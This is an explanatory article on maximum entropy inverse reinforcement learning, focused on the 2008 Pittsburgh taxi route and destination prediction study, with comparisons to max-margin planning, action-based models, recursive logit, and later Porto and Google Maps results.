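# Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and the Pittsburgh taxi study

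## Inferring a reward from observed routes

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward, which is a score for each situation, and a program learns to behave in a way that maximizes its total reward. In IRL, the behavior is given and the task is to find a reward that would explain it. Engineers have worked on versions of this problem since 1964, when Rudolf Kalman asked whether a given controller was the best possible one for some cost function, and many still call it inverse optimal control.

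In 2008 Brian Ziebart, Andrew Maas, Andrew Bagnell and Anind Dey of Carnegie Mellon University introduced maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and tested it on over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) describes the method and compares it with other ways of inferring a reward. A few months later, in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), the same four added information about traffic and time of day and applied the model to navigation.

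Drivers mostly don't take the fastest route. In *Trip Router with Individualized Preferences (TRIP)*, Letchner, Krumm and Horvitz (2006) used GPS logs of 2,517 trips by 102 drivers around Seattle to estimate how fast traffic moved on each road at each time of day, and then computed the fastest route for every trip. Only 34.5% of the trips followed it. Ziebart and colleagues quote this as 35% and say the comparison was with a popular commercial route planner, which isn't quite right. Agreement with a conventional planner, which used fixed road speeds, was lower, at 30%. Two routes had to overlap on 95% of their distance to count as the same, so some of the mismatches may be small detours.

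Some of those drivers may also not have known about the faster road. Letchner and colleagues assumed that this rarely happens to locals driving in familiar areas, but they admitted that they could not tell from their data whether a driver took a slower route by preference or out of ignorance.

Ziebart and colleagues also studied preferences more directly by surveying 21 college students who drove regularly in Pittsburgh. The students chose routes between familiar places under six conditions, such as the morning rush hour or just after snow. The trip they knew best was also the one they disagreed about most. It had seven possible routes, and none got more than 8 of the 21 votes under any condition. Four commercial mapping services gave three different routes for that trip. Fifteen students changed their route with the conditions. Eighteen liked interstates and none disliked them, but the group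 split almost evenly on exploring unfamiliar areas. The survey was small and covered students rather than taxi drivers, but it makes it hard to believe that everyone is trying to minimize travel time and doing it badly.

TRIP was a partial attempt to learn drivers' reasons from their driving. It measured how much slower than necessary each driver's trips were, then applied a matching discount to every road that driver had used before. This method reproduced 46.6% of held-out trips. But because the discount applies to particular streets, it doesn't help in parts of town where the driver has never been, and once a driver has used every road, TRIP recommends the fastest route again. Letchner and colleagues suggested learning about classes of road instead, which the taxi papers do.

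### Routes as a decision process

The standard model for a problem like this is a Markov decision process (MDP), which describes sequential choices using states, actions, transitions and rewards. On a road map, the states are road segments and the actions are the turns available at the end of each segment. The transitions specify which segment each turn leads to. The destination is a state where the trip ends and no more rewards accrue. Since people mostly drive to get somewhere rather than for pleasure, it is easier to talk about costs, which are negative rewards. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible turn for every segment.

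In an invented road network, a driver wants to get from the station to a hotel. At the first junction they can join the interstate, which runs all the way there, or take Main Street, which later forks into Market Street and River Road. Both of these end at the hotel.

| Route | Interstate miles | Street miles | Left turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Main Street, then Market Street | 0 | 4 | 2 |
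| Main Street, then River Road | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The columns are features, and each row holds one route's feature counts. The usual assumption is that a route's cost is a weighted sum of these counts, cost = θ · f, where f is the list of counts and θ the list of weights. Suppose an interstate mile costs 1 and a street mile costs 2, the minutes they take at 60 and 30 miles an hour. On time alone, Market Street is the best route, at eight minutes against ten for each of the others. If a driver dislikes each left turn as much as an extra minute of driving, all three routes cost 10. If each turn is as bad as two extra minutes, Market Street costs the most. A driver who passes up the fastest route may therefore be acting sensibly on costs that a travel-time planner leaves out.

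The method estimates road costs rather than counting how often drivers turn each way at each junction, because the best turn depends on the driver's destination and on conditions on the roads ahead. A table of turn frequencies would need a separate entry for every combination of junction, destination and traffic, and most entries would be empty. The Pittsburgh network has over 300,000 road segments. In the Seattle data, only 10.8% of trips were repeats, with the same driver, starting point and destination.

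Left turns, by contrast, occur all over the city, so a program can learn their weight from trips on one side and use it on the other. Ziebart and colleagues assume that the weights stay the same whatever the destination, so trips to thousands of different places can all help estimate the same few numbers. If Market Street jams, lowering the reward for that one road is enough to change the predicted routes all over the network, whereas the frequency table would need new counts at every junction that leads there. Abbeel and Ng (2004) write in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning as a field presupposes that the reward is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

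Some evidence for this comes from robots. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) trained a route planner on example paths in one region of a map and tested it in another. The planner followed roads in the new region when the examples had kept to the road, and showed what they call clandestine behavior when the examples had avoided it.

The transfer depends on the driver responding sensibly to costs and on the features covering what the driver cares about. Suppose drivers avoid River Road because it floods, and no feature records flooding. The learning procedure may then attribute the avoidance to street miles in general, which would distort the estimated cost of every other street in the city.

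### Many rewards fit the same driving

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the inverse problem for MDPs, which is to find the reward given optimal behavior and everything else about the process. They found that a large set of rewards makes the same behavior optimal, a problem they call degeneracy.

Suppose the driver in the example always takes the interstate. Setting all the weights to zero satisfies the problem as stated, because every route then has a reward of zero and the interstate is optimal along with all the others. But this solution doesn't explain why the driver chooses the interstate.

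The ambiguity is more troublesome when the competing weights are plausible. If an interstate mile has a penalty of 1, a street mile 3 and a left turn 0, the three routes have total penalties of 10, 12 and 15. If a street mile instead has a penalty of 2.5 and a left turn 5, the totals are 10, 20 and 12.5. The interstate route is best in both cases, but the first set of weights describes someone who dislikes streets and the second describes someone who strongly dislikes left turns. On a new trip where a single left turn would save a mile of streets, the first person would turn and the second would not. The observed choice therefore doesn't settle what a driver would do on unseen trips, which the learned reward was supposed to predict.

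Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that separates the observed policy most sharply from its alternatives. This rules out the all-zero reward, but it is a convention, since the observed routes don't show whether the driver finds the alternatives much worse or only slightly worse. Observing more trips helps, since a driver seen on both of the trips above would reveal their preferences. Some ambiguity remains however many trips are observed, because doubling all the weights never changes which route is best.

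In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) adds a more basic reason to call the problem ill-posed, which is that nobody should believe the person being observed is truly optimal for some simple MDP. Dropping that assumption can help a little. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that a constant reward, which explains any behavior if the person is assumed to be optimal, no longer does so in the maximum entropy framework, where choices are probabilistic and better ones are more likely.

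### Matching the totals

Abbeel and Ng avoided the problem by seeking a policy that does as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, without trying to recover that reward.

Because cost is linear in the features, a model can match the driver's average cost without anyone knowing the weights. Suppose that over ten trips the driver takes the interstate six times, Market Street twice and River Road twice. The average trip then has 6 interstate miles, 1.8 street miles and 0.4 left turns. The average cost is 6 times the interstate weight, plus 1.8 times the street weight, plus 0.4 times the left-turn weight. Any model whose trips have the same average features has the same average cost, whatever the weights are.

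Abbeel and Ng prove an approximate version. If the weights' absolute values sum to at most 1, and the model's average counts are within a distance ε of the expert's, then the two average rewards differ by at most ε. (Their averages discount later steps, which doesn't affect the argument.) If the true reward isn't quite linear in the features, the possible shortfall grows in proportion to the largest error in the linear approximation.

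Their algorithm builds a collection of policies, starting with an arbitrary one. At each step, it finds the weights under which the expert outscores every policy in the collection by the widest margin, then adds the best policy for those weights. It stops when no weights give the expert a lead of more than ε. Usually no single policy in the collection matches the expert's averages, so the final answer is a mixture that selects one policy at random, with assigned probabilities, at the start of each trip and follows it throughout. Abbeel and Ng state explicitly that the weights found along the way need not be the expert's.

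Matching the totals may be enough for a robot that only has to perform well, but it is much too weak a requirement for predicting a driver, because many different patterns of driving have the same totals. If interstate miles were the only feature in the example, a model that used the interstate on 60% of trips would match perfectly however it divided the remaining trips between Market Street and River Road.

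Ziebart and colleagues give a more absurd example. A driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month of trips. A model could match both totals by predicting that the driver avoids interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and on that trip drives in circles on the interstate for 136 miles and crosses 12 bridges. If those are the features that matter, the guarantee holds and the predicted routes do exactly as well as the driver's, but the model is useless for predicting where the driver will go. The maximum entropy model is a rule for choosing among all the patterns of driving that match the observed totals.

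Each policy in a mixture is optimal for some set of weights, so the mixture also gives zero probability to any route that is never optimal, even if the driver has taken it. In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2009) count it as an advantage of their own model that every route in the training data gets some probability.

### Two rival methods

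Before the taxi papers, Ratliff and colleagues tried to settle the ambiguity with maximum margin planning (MMP), the method they used on their robots. MMP looks for weights under which the demonstrated route scores higher than every alternative by a margin that grows with the difference between the routes. In a simple version, the margin is the number of places the alternative visits that the demonstrated route does not, so the required gap is small for a near-copy and large for a very different route. MMP then chooses the smallest weights that meet this requirement. The margin requirement rules out the all-zero reward, which gives every route the same score.

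If the driver takes the interstate on Monday and Market Street on Tuesday, for the same trip in the same conditions, no weights can fit both examples, because the interstate would have to beat Market Street by a margin and also lose to it by a margin. Missing features cause the same difficulty. If the driver always picks River Road for its view over a parallel street with identical miles and turns, no weights on miles and turns can give the two routes different rewards.

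MMP still works when this happens. Ratliff and colleagues included slack terms that let an example miss its margin for a penalty, and the method finds the compromise with the lowest total penalty. Bagnell, who worked on both MMP and the taxi papers, describes MMP as agnostic about whether the demonstrator is optimizing anything. It measures success by agreement with the route taken, whereas Abbeel and Ng use equal reward. However, MMP can't represent the inconsistency. It predicts a single best route and gives no probabilities, so it treats a driver who splits 60 to 40 between two routes as one who always takes the same route, with some errors. Ziebart and colleagues regard this as a serious drawback for human driving, where imperfect behavior and incomplete features are normal.

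The other rival, the action-based model, does assign probabilities. Two separate groups had used it for IRL in 2007. It assumes that a driver at a junction considers each possible turn and works out the reward of the best route available after it, written Q\*. The probability of a turn is proportional to exp(Q\*), so better turns are more likely but bad ones remain possible. The model can therefore account for a driver who chooses inconsistently, and it treats the effects of a missing feature as randomness in the driver's choices.

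Assigning probabilities turn by turn can make equally good routes unequally likely, purely because of where the roads divide. With the weights that made all three routes cost 10, the best route via Main Street is exactly as good as the interstate, so each option gets 50% at the first junction. At the fork, Market Street and River Road split Main Street's half and end up with 25% each. Ziebart and colleagues make this point with a similar network and note that the probabilities change for the return trip. In the invented network, all three roads meet at the hotel, so a driver going back at the same costs would take each with probability one third.

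The action-based model can even give the highest probability to the worst route. If the interstate route were a fifth of a mile longer, it would have the lowest reward of the three, but the model would still give it about 45%, against 27.5% for each of the others. This problem is called label bias, a term borrowed from work on labeling sequences of text. It arises because the model divides probability among the options at each turn rather than among whole routes, so a route through a part of town with many forks loses a share at every one.

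Fitting the model is also harder. The search for the best weights is not convex, so it can get stuck on weights that no small change improves, even if better ones exist. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the fitted model has no guarantee like Abbeel and Ng's, so even with the best weights, its predicted trips may not have the same reward as the driver's real ones.

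## The maximum entropy model of route choice

Many distributions over routes match a driver's totals, and Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy. Entropy, −Σ P log P summed over the routes, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. It is zero when one route is certain and highest when all routes are equally likely. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes argued that someone who knows only certain averages should use the highest-entropy distribution that matches them, because any other distribution adds an assumption the averages don't support.

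Interstate miles are again the only feature for the driver who uses the interstate on 60% of trips. Giving the other 40% entirely to Market Street yields an entropy of 0.97 bits. Splitting it evenly between Market Street and River Road yields 1.37 bits, which is the maximum, so the maximum entropy model (MaxEnt) predicts 20% for each street.

The general solution uses Lagrange multipliers, the standard method for maximizing something under constraints. Each feature gets a multiplier θ for the requirement that its average match the driver's, and one more multiplier, λ, makes the probabilities add up to 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each route's probability is zero:

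−log P(route) − 1 + θ · f + λ = 0

The logarithm of a route's probability is therefore θ · f plus a constant, which gives

P(route) = exp(θ · f) / Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all routes between the same two places. The multipliers are now reward weights. Because θ · f is a reward rather than a cost, a feature that drivers dislike has a negative weight.

Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and a route with one more unit of reward than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. Doubling all the weights doubles that difference in reward and raises the ratio to 7.4. The size of the weights therefore reflects how consistently drivers take the better route.

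### Fitting the weights

The weights that solve the entropy problem also make the observed routes most probable, so fitting the model is ordinary maximum likelihood. The log probability of an observed route is θ · f − log Z. The derivative of log Z with respect to a weight is the model's expected count of that feature, so the gradient of the average log likelihood is the observed average count minus the expected count.

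Suppose three routes have 10, 11 and 12 miles of street, and the weight on a street mile is −1. Their probabilities are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the expected count is 10.425 miles. If drivers average 10.6 miles, the gradient is +0.175, so the weight moves toward zero and the longer routes become more likely. The weight settles at about −0.64, where the probabilities are 0.554, 0.292 and 0.154 and the expected count is 10.6 miles.

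This search can't get stuck on a second-best answer, because the log likelihood has no lower peaks. With many trips, the program averages the differences between each driver's counts and the model's counts for the same origin and destination. Once the counts match, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of equal average reward applies.

The model is fitted to a sample of trips, which may differ from the drivers' long-run habits. Ziebart and colleagues note that the sampling error grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of features. Exact matching can still overfit. If every driver in the sample took the 10-mile route, no finite weight would match an average of exactly 10. In the later taxi paper, Ziebart and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty that grows with the square of each weight. They also multiply each cost by a positive factor at each update, so a cost that starts positive stays positive.

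### Adding up routes without listing them

Both Z and the expected counts are sums over every route, and just twenty two-way forks in a row make more than a million routes. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by working backward from the destination. Let Z(s) be the sum of exp(reward) over all routes from place s to the destination. Z(s) equals 1 at the destination, and everywhere else it is the sum over the available turns of exp(reward of the turn) × Z(next place).

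Suppose the invented network has the weights that made all three routes cost 10, with Main Street accounting for 4 of that and the last stretch, on either Market Street or River Road, for 6. At the fork, each street contributes exp(−6), so Z is 2 exp(−6). At the first junction, Main Street contributes exp(−4) × 2 exp(−6), or 2 exp(−10), and the interstate contributes exp(−10). A turn's probability is its share of the total, so Main Street gets two thirds of the trips and the interstate one third. Main Street's trips then divide evenly at the fork, so each route gets one third of all trips.

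In the action-based model, only the best route after each turn counts, so the second route along Main Street does not increase that street's share. This causes the model's label bias and the split of 50, 25 and 25%. MaxEnt instead gives each route a probability of one third in both directions.

A forward pass does the same sum from the origin, giving the total weight of all the ways to reach each place. The expected number of times a trip uses a road is the total weight at the road's start, times exp(reward of the road), times Z at its far end, divided by Z at the origin. For Market Street this is exp(−4) × exp(−6) × 1 / (3 exp(−10)), or one third. Since the route via Market Street has two left turns, the expected number of left turns per trip is two thirds. Fitting the weights requires these expected counts.

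Real road networks contain loops, so the number of possible routes is infinite. The algorithm stops after a fixed number of steps, which leaves out very long routes. For the comparison of methods in Pittsburgh, Ziebart and colleagues also considered only a limited class of reasonably good routes, partly for speed and partly to limit loops. Loops usually have little effect. In *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, Zimmermann and Frejinger (2020) give an example with four junctions and one loop, where routes that don't repeat a junction have about 97% of the probability. But if the cost of driving is low enough, Z can be infinite. If every road led to three others at a cost of 1 each, one more step would triple the number of routes while dividing the weight of each by only about 2.7.

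### Guessing the destination

The same sums give a forecast of where a driver is going. Suppose a driver who started at A has reached B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each destination is proportional to

P(destination) × Z(B to destination) / Z(A to destination)

P(destination) is the prior, the probability of that destination before the trip began. The reward for the road already driven is the same for every destination, so it cancels out. The ratio is high when the driver has made good progress toward a destination and low when they have moved away from it.

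Suppose the hotel and the airport each have a route cost of 10 from A, and only one route to each is worth considering. From B, the cost is 6 to the hotel and 12 to the airport. The hotel's ratio is exp(4) and the airport's is exp(−2), so the drive so far favors the hotel by about 400 to 1. If the driver goes to the airport ten times as often as to the hotel, the odds are still 40 to 1 for the hotel. When two destinations lie in the same direction, the prediction depends mostly on the prior. Ziebart and colleagues map an example in which a westbound taxi is very unlikely to be heading for any of three eastern destinations, and the probabilities of the two western ones differ mainly because of the prior.

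### When two routes are nearly the same

Predicting equal shares for equal routes isn't always better. Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019), in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, raise an objection familiar from transport research. If Market Street and River Road separate only for the last few yards before the hotel, drivers would hardly think of them as two routes. They would be choosing between the interstate and Main Street, so the sensible prediction is 50, 25 and 25%, which Ziebart and colleagues treat as a defect.

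MaxEnt has difficulty with overlapping routes because the odds it gives between two routes depend only on their rewards. If Main Street ran straight to the hotel and had the same reward as the interstate, each would get half the trips. If a mapmaker then recorded the last few yards of Main Street as two parallel roads, its share would rise to two thirds, even though nothing had changed for drivers. The action-based model correctly keeps the interstate at 50% and gives each version of Main Street 25%, but only by accident, since it predicts the same split when the two versions separate near the start and share almost no road.

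Mai and colleagues respond with a generalized model that adds a number, μ, for each road segment. In the three-route example, a fork into two equally good routes counts as 2 to the power μ routes. When μ is 1, the fork counts as two routes and the model is ordinary MaxEnt. As μ approaches zero, the count approaches one and the shares approach 50, 25 and 25%. When μ is 0.5, the shares are about 41, 29 and 29%. The program learns μ from features of the network, such as the number of roads entering and leaving a segment and a measure of how much the routes through it overlap.

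On 1,832 taxi trips over a network of 7,288 links, the generalized model predicted at least 90% of the road segments correctly on 67.1% of held-out trips, against 63.5% for the standard model, a difference of about 13 trips. The log probability of the held-out routes also rose from −566.4 to −523.4. The improvement is modest, and the correction depends on the direction of travel. On the way back from the hotel, all three roads leave from the same place, so equally good routes each get a probability of one third whatever μ is, even if two of them merge after a few yards.

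### The same model in transport research

Transport researchers reached the MaxEnt formula from a different starting point. In recursive logit, which Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlström introduced in 2013, a driver chooses one link at a time. Each option has a value made up of its own reward, the expected value of the rest of the trip, and a random term that the driver knows and the researcher doesn't. The driver takes the best option. If the random terms are independent and follow the extreme value distribution, a standard assumption in economics, the expected value at each place is

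V(s) = log Σ exp(reward of the turn + V(next place))

This is the logarithm of the backward pass, with V = log Z. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, call it the soft Bellman recursion. They show that recursive logit, MaxEnt and the logit form of dynamic discrete choice all use it. Economists use dynamic discrete choice to model decisions that affect later options. Multiplying the turn probabilities along a route cancels every V except the one at the origin, which leaves exp(reward of the route) / Z.

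The maximum entropy model is equivalent to recursive logit only if each turn leads to a definite road, rewards add up without discounting, the trip is certain to reach its destination, and driving in loops doesn't increase the total reward. Under these conditions the models give the same probabilities, but they make different assumptions about the driver. Recursive logit assumes that the driver always takes the best option, for reasons the researcher can't fully observe, while the entropy argument doesn't require this assumption.

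Zimmermann and Frejinger describe the 2008 model as equivalent to recursive logit and say the two fields developed their methods independently. They trace the idea of avoiding a list of routes to Robert Dial's 1971 work on assigning traffic to roads. Akamatsu and Bell used recursive formulations for traffic flows in the 1990s, and by 1994 John Rust had described how to estimate the parameters of a decision process from observed choices. Much of the mathematics was therefore already in use when the taxi papers appeared.

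The transport version also has a computational advantage. Each Z is a weighted sum of the Zs at neighboring places, so a computer can find them all by solving linear equations, with loops included and no cutoff on route length. Allowing for overlap between routes removes this advantage because it makes the equations nonlinear. In a study of cyclists on a network of 42,384 links, which Zimmermann and Frejinger cite, estimating the basic recursive logit took one hour, while estimating a nested version that allows similar routes to share unobserved attractions took 336 hours.

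### Random outcomes and an inexact algorithm

A turn on a road map leads where the driver intends, but in many decision processes an action's outcome is partly random. For these processes, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied exp(reward) by the probability of the random outcomes along the route. They presented this as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behavior.

The 2008 formula can be badly wrong when costs depend on chance. Suppose a ferry costs nothing half the time and 20 the other half, while a bridge always costs 5. The ferry costs 10 on average, so most people would take the bridge. The formula adds the weights of the free and 20-cost crossings, which come to about 0.5, and compares them with exp(−5), or 0.007, for the bridge, so it gives the ferry 99% of the trips. It also treats the ferry's cost as something travelers can choose, and so predicts that nearly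 all of those crossings are free.

In 2009 Ziebart and colleagues proposed a new recursion for random outcomes, and in 2010 Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey developed the principle of maximum causal entropy. Under this principle, an action's probability can depend on what has already happened but not on how later chance events turn out. The calculation averages future value over the possible outcomes before taking the exponential, so the ferry counts as exp(−10) and the bridge gets 99%. Mai and colleagues point out that the 2008 and 2010 models are identical when nothing is random.

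Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the 2008 algorithm doesn't always compute the gradient of the 2008 formula exactly, and Ziebart confirmed to them that it is approximate. Their proof uses a world where every action leads to a random place, with all places equally likely. The algorithm predicts equal visits everywhere, while the formula predicts more visits to places with high rewards. But nobody could steer in such a world, so the visits would actually be equal. The proof therefore shows that the algorithm and the formula disagree, but it doesn't show that the algorithm predicts behavior badly.

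Snoswell and colleagues wrote an exact algorithm and compared it with the 2008 algorithm on FrozenLake, a test problem in which an agent crosses a 16-square grid and often slides the wrong way. They measured error as the value an agent would lose, summed over starting squares, by planning with the learned reward instead of the true one. The average error was 55.2 for the exact algorithm, 634.0 for the 2008 algorithm, and 596.7 for a version that Ziebart and colleagues revised in 2010. This is strong evidence against using the old algorithm where outcomes are random, but we can infer little from it about how the algorithm performs on roads.

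Their test on taxis in Porto, Portugal, is more relevant because Porto's road network is deterministic and about as large as Pittsburgh's. They trained on 13,551 trips and tested on 5,808. In the first version of the paper, they report that the 2008 algorithm's predicted routes shared a median of 31.4% of their distance with the real ones. Taking the shortest route scored 50.5%, and random weights scored 27.1%. The exact algorithm did better than all of these.

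The proof's random world can't explain Porto, but other faults in the 2008 algorithm could affect a road network with a known destination. As printed, its backward pass starts with Z = 1 everywhere, as if a trip could end at any place. This error fades with more iterations if unfinished routes keep losing weight, but stopping early would distort the result. The printed forward pass also has its indices reversed, so it moves traffic from one road to another using the probability of the opposite move. A program that implemented this line as printed would miscount visits even on a one-way street. The algorithm in Ziebart and colleagues' later taxi paper avoids both faults by setting Z = 1 only at the destination and building up the forward sums in the right direction, though it still leaves out routes beyond its length limit.

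The Porto predictions also suggest that training failed. The feature counts of the predicted and actual routes differed by a median of 178 km. Given how Snoswell and colleagues defined the features, a typical predicted route must have been at least 60 km long, although no real trip exceeded 29 km. Weights that reward driving on some roads could produce such detours. The multiplicative updates in the later Pittsburgh work prevent such weights if the costs start out positive, but Snoswell and colleagues used a general-purpose optimizer. Their exact algorithm fits the same MaxEnt formula and beat the shortest route, so the poor score in Porto is evidence against the 2008 training procedure, at least as they implemented it, rather than against the formula.

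## How well the learned reward predicts routes and destinations

The taxi method did much better in Pittsburgh than it later did in Porto. Ziebart and colleagues gave GPS loggers to 25 Yellow Cab drivers for 12 weeks and collected over 3,000 hours of driving data. The drivers had between one month and 40 years of experience, with a median of nine years, and all had lived in the area for at least 15 years.

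The loggers took a reading every 6 to 10 seconds, which left some doubt about which roads a taxi used in between. Ziebart and colleagues inferred the roads with a particle filter, which simulates many vehicles on the road map and favors those that best fit the readings. They then split the traces into about 13,000 trips, starting a new one whenever a taxi had barely moved for a while. Such stops are hard to interpret, because letting out a passenger can take no longer than waiting at a red light. Neither of the 2008 papers describes separating trips with a passenger from trips without one, although an empty taxi may be cruising for fares rather than heading for a destination. The researchers discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or too circular, which probably removed some of this cruising.

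### The first comparison

In the paper that introduced the method, Ziebart and colleagues trained on 20% of the remaining trips, or about 1,850, and tested on the other 7,403. They described each route with 22 features: the miles driven in each category of road type, speed and lane count, and how many times the driver went straight or turned left, right, hard left or hard right. All drivers shared one set of weights. Each method received a trip's origin and destination and predicted the route between them.

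| Method | Distance match | 90% match | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| MaxEnt | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

MaxEnt matched at least 90% of the route on about 730 more trips than the fastest-route method did. The fastest-route method was a fairly weak baseline because it estimated travel times from each road's speed category and ignored traffic. Against the best action-based variant, MaxEnt's lead was about one percentage point in distance matched, or about 165 more trips at the 90% level. Ziebart and colleagues report that MaxEnt's advantages are statistically significant at the 1% level. But the same 25 drivers made all 7,403 test trips, so the test provides less evidence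 than 7,403 independent trips would.

The two action-based rows use the same weights. One predicts the most probable route under the turn-by-turn model, and the other ignores those probabilities and predicts the route with the highest reward. They differ by less than half a point, so label bias did little harm when predicting a single route. MaxEnt's most probable route is always the one with the highest reward, so its remaining one-point lead must come from better weights. Label bias may still have contributed to that lead by distorting the action-based weights during training.

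The gap in log probability looks larger. If the logarithms are natural, a typical observed route had a probability of about 1 in 940 under MaxEnt and 1 in 2,700 under the action-based model. According to the paper's text, this was measured on the training routes, but according to the caption of the results table, it was measured on withheld ones. With only 22 features and well over a thousand training trips, results on the two sets would probably be close.

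More seriously, Ziebart and colleagues don't say whether they calculated the log probabilities over the same limited class of routes on which they trained MaxEnt. If they did, and the action-based model had to spread its probability over the whole network, part of MaxEnt's advantage came from spreading its probability over fewer routes.

The learned weights also give a penalty for each kind of road and turn. Ziebart and colleagues converted these penalties to seconds by assuming that drivers cover an interstate mile at 65 miles per hour, which takes about 55 seconds. On this scale, every road segment adds a penalty of 1.4 seconds regardless of its length, so a route with 50 segments is penalized 28 seconds more than an otherwise identical route with 30. This penalty might reflect delays at junctions or a dislike of complicated routes, and the model cannot distinguish the two. The values in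 seconds also don't show how consistently the drivers chose the route with the lower total penalty.

### Adding traffic and individual roads

For *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart and colleagues asked the taxi drivers what influenced their routes. The drivers rated accidents and construction highest, at about 4.5 and 4.4 on a five-point scale. Time of day and sporting events scored about 4.3 each, and weather scored lowest at 3.6. The new model included accidents, congestion and closures, using traffic reports collected every 15 minutes. It also had separate versions of the road features for five periods of the day and for weekdays and weekends, so it could learn, for example, that drivers avoid the interstate only at rush hour. The researchers left sporting events and weather for later work.

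The new model also gave every road segment its own adjustable weight in the reward, to account for anything the other features missed. With over 300,000 segments and only a few thousand trips, the model could easily overfit its training data, so it needed the penalty on large weights. The segment weights can improve predictions for the same drivers in the same city, but they don't help in a city that isn't in the training data.

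This time Ziebart and colleagues trained on 80% of the trips and tested on the other 20%. On average, the model's predicted routes matched 82.6% of the distance driven, and 61.0% of the predictions matched at least 90% of it. For the fastest route, the figures were 72.5% and 44.0%. The test left out maximum margin planning and the action-based model, so it doesn't show whether they would have done as well with the same features.

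The fastest-route method scored almost the same in both papers, which suggests that the two sets of test trips were about equally difficult. MaxEnt's higher scores in the second paper may therefore come from the new features, from having about four times as many training trips, or from both. The paper doesn't separate the two effects for route prediction.

Another test, predicting a driver's next turn when the destination is known, isolates the effect of traffic and time information. At 55,725 junctions with more than one option, the MaxEnt model was right 91.0% of the time without this information and 93.2% with it. The best rival, a Markov model that looks up what drivers did at the same junction after arriving by the same few roads, was right 86.2% of the time. Most of MaxEnt's advantage therefore did not depend on traffic and time information.

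Another version of the Markov model took the destination into account. Ziebart and colleagues divided the map into a grid and counted turns separately for each destination cell. With one cell covering the whole map, which amounts to ignoring the destination, the model predicted 85.8% of turns. Accuracy fell to 83.5% with 100 cells and 59.3% with four million, because the model had too few past trips to learn from for each cell.

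When the Markov model predicted whole routes, only about 30% of its predictions matched at least 90% of the driver's actual route. One wrong turn can take the rest of a predicted route far from the actual one, whereas a model that predicts one turn at a time starts each prediction from the driver's true position, even after a mistake.

### Guessing where a taxi is going

In the first paper, Ziebart and colleagues tested destination prediction only on trips that ended at one of five places around Pittsburgh. They measured how often the model picked the right place after seeing up to 40% of the route. They didn't compare it with any other method, and choosing from five known places is much easier than finding a destination anywhere in the city.

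The second paper uses a harder test, with 1,881 withheld trips and no complete list of possible destinations. The main competing method was Predestination, which Krumm and Horvitz (2006) developed using 7,335 trips by 169 drivers, nearly all from the Seattle area. Predestination divides the map into cells and favors those that the driver seems to be approaching efficiently. The table gives the average distance in kilometers between the predicted and true destinations. For the two competing methods, it gives the result from whichever version did best at each stage of the trip.

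| Share of trip observed | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt, average location | 6.70 | 5.81 | 5.01 | 4.70 | 3.98 | 3.32 |
| Predestination | 7.74 | 7.26 | 5.17 | 4.46 | 3.95 | 3.69 |
| Markov model | 9.31 | 8.50 | 7.91 | 7.58 | 6.94 | 6.40 |

MaxEnt's destination predictions were more accurate than Predestination's by at least a kilometer early in the trip and by a smaller distance near the end, but Predestination did slightly better at 60% and 80% of the trip. In a later review of their work, Ziebart and colleagues claim an advantage for MaxEnt only for the first 10 to 30% of a trip and at 90%.

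The Pittsburgh study compared the maximum entropy model with a simplified version of Predestination. Krumm and Horvitz's original system also used each driver's past destinations and the type of land in each cell, since trips rarely end in places like lakes. In Pittsburgh, both systems used the same simpler prior, based on where the trip began. This allows a fair comparison of how well they interpret a partial route, but the original Predestination might have done better. The difference may be smaller for taxis than for private cars, because passengers choose the destinations and a driver's history is less informative.

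The MaxEnt figures come from averaging the possible destinations, weighted by their probabilities. When the single most probable destination was used instead, the error after 10% of the trip was 11.18 km rather than 6.70 km. Averaging reduces the typical error by choosing a point between the possible destinations, but that point may not be a plausible destination itself. A navigation device that warns of trouble ahead would do better to use the full set of probabilities.

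### The same methods in Google Maps

The Pittsburgh results are hard to check because neither paper announces a release of the GPS traces and there seems to be no public copy. The largest later test also uses private data. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), researchers at Google applied IRL to a worldwide road network with 200 million states, using 110 million routes for training and 10 million for validation. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the whole route exactly.

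Google's baseline was the fastest route, adjusted with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. It predicted 42.83% of car trips correctly, and the final IRL model predicted 49.58%. The researchers report a relative improvement of 15.9%. They also ran smaller tests covering nine urban areas, and the table shows the percentage of car trips that each combination of method and reward type predicted exactly.

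| Method | Linear reward | Separate value for each road | Neural network plus road values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | 42.44 | 48.53 | 46.82 |
| Action-based | 45.24 | 49.00 | 49.88 |
| MaxEnt | 45.21 | 49.22 | 50.07 |
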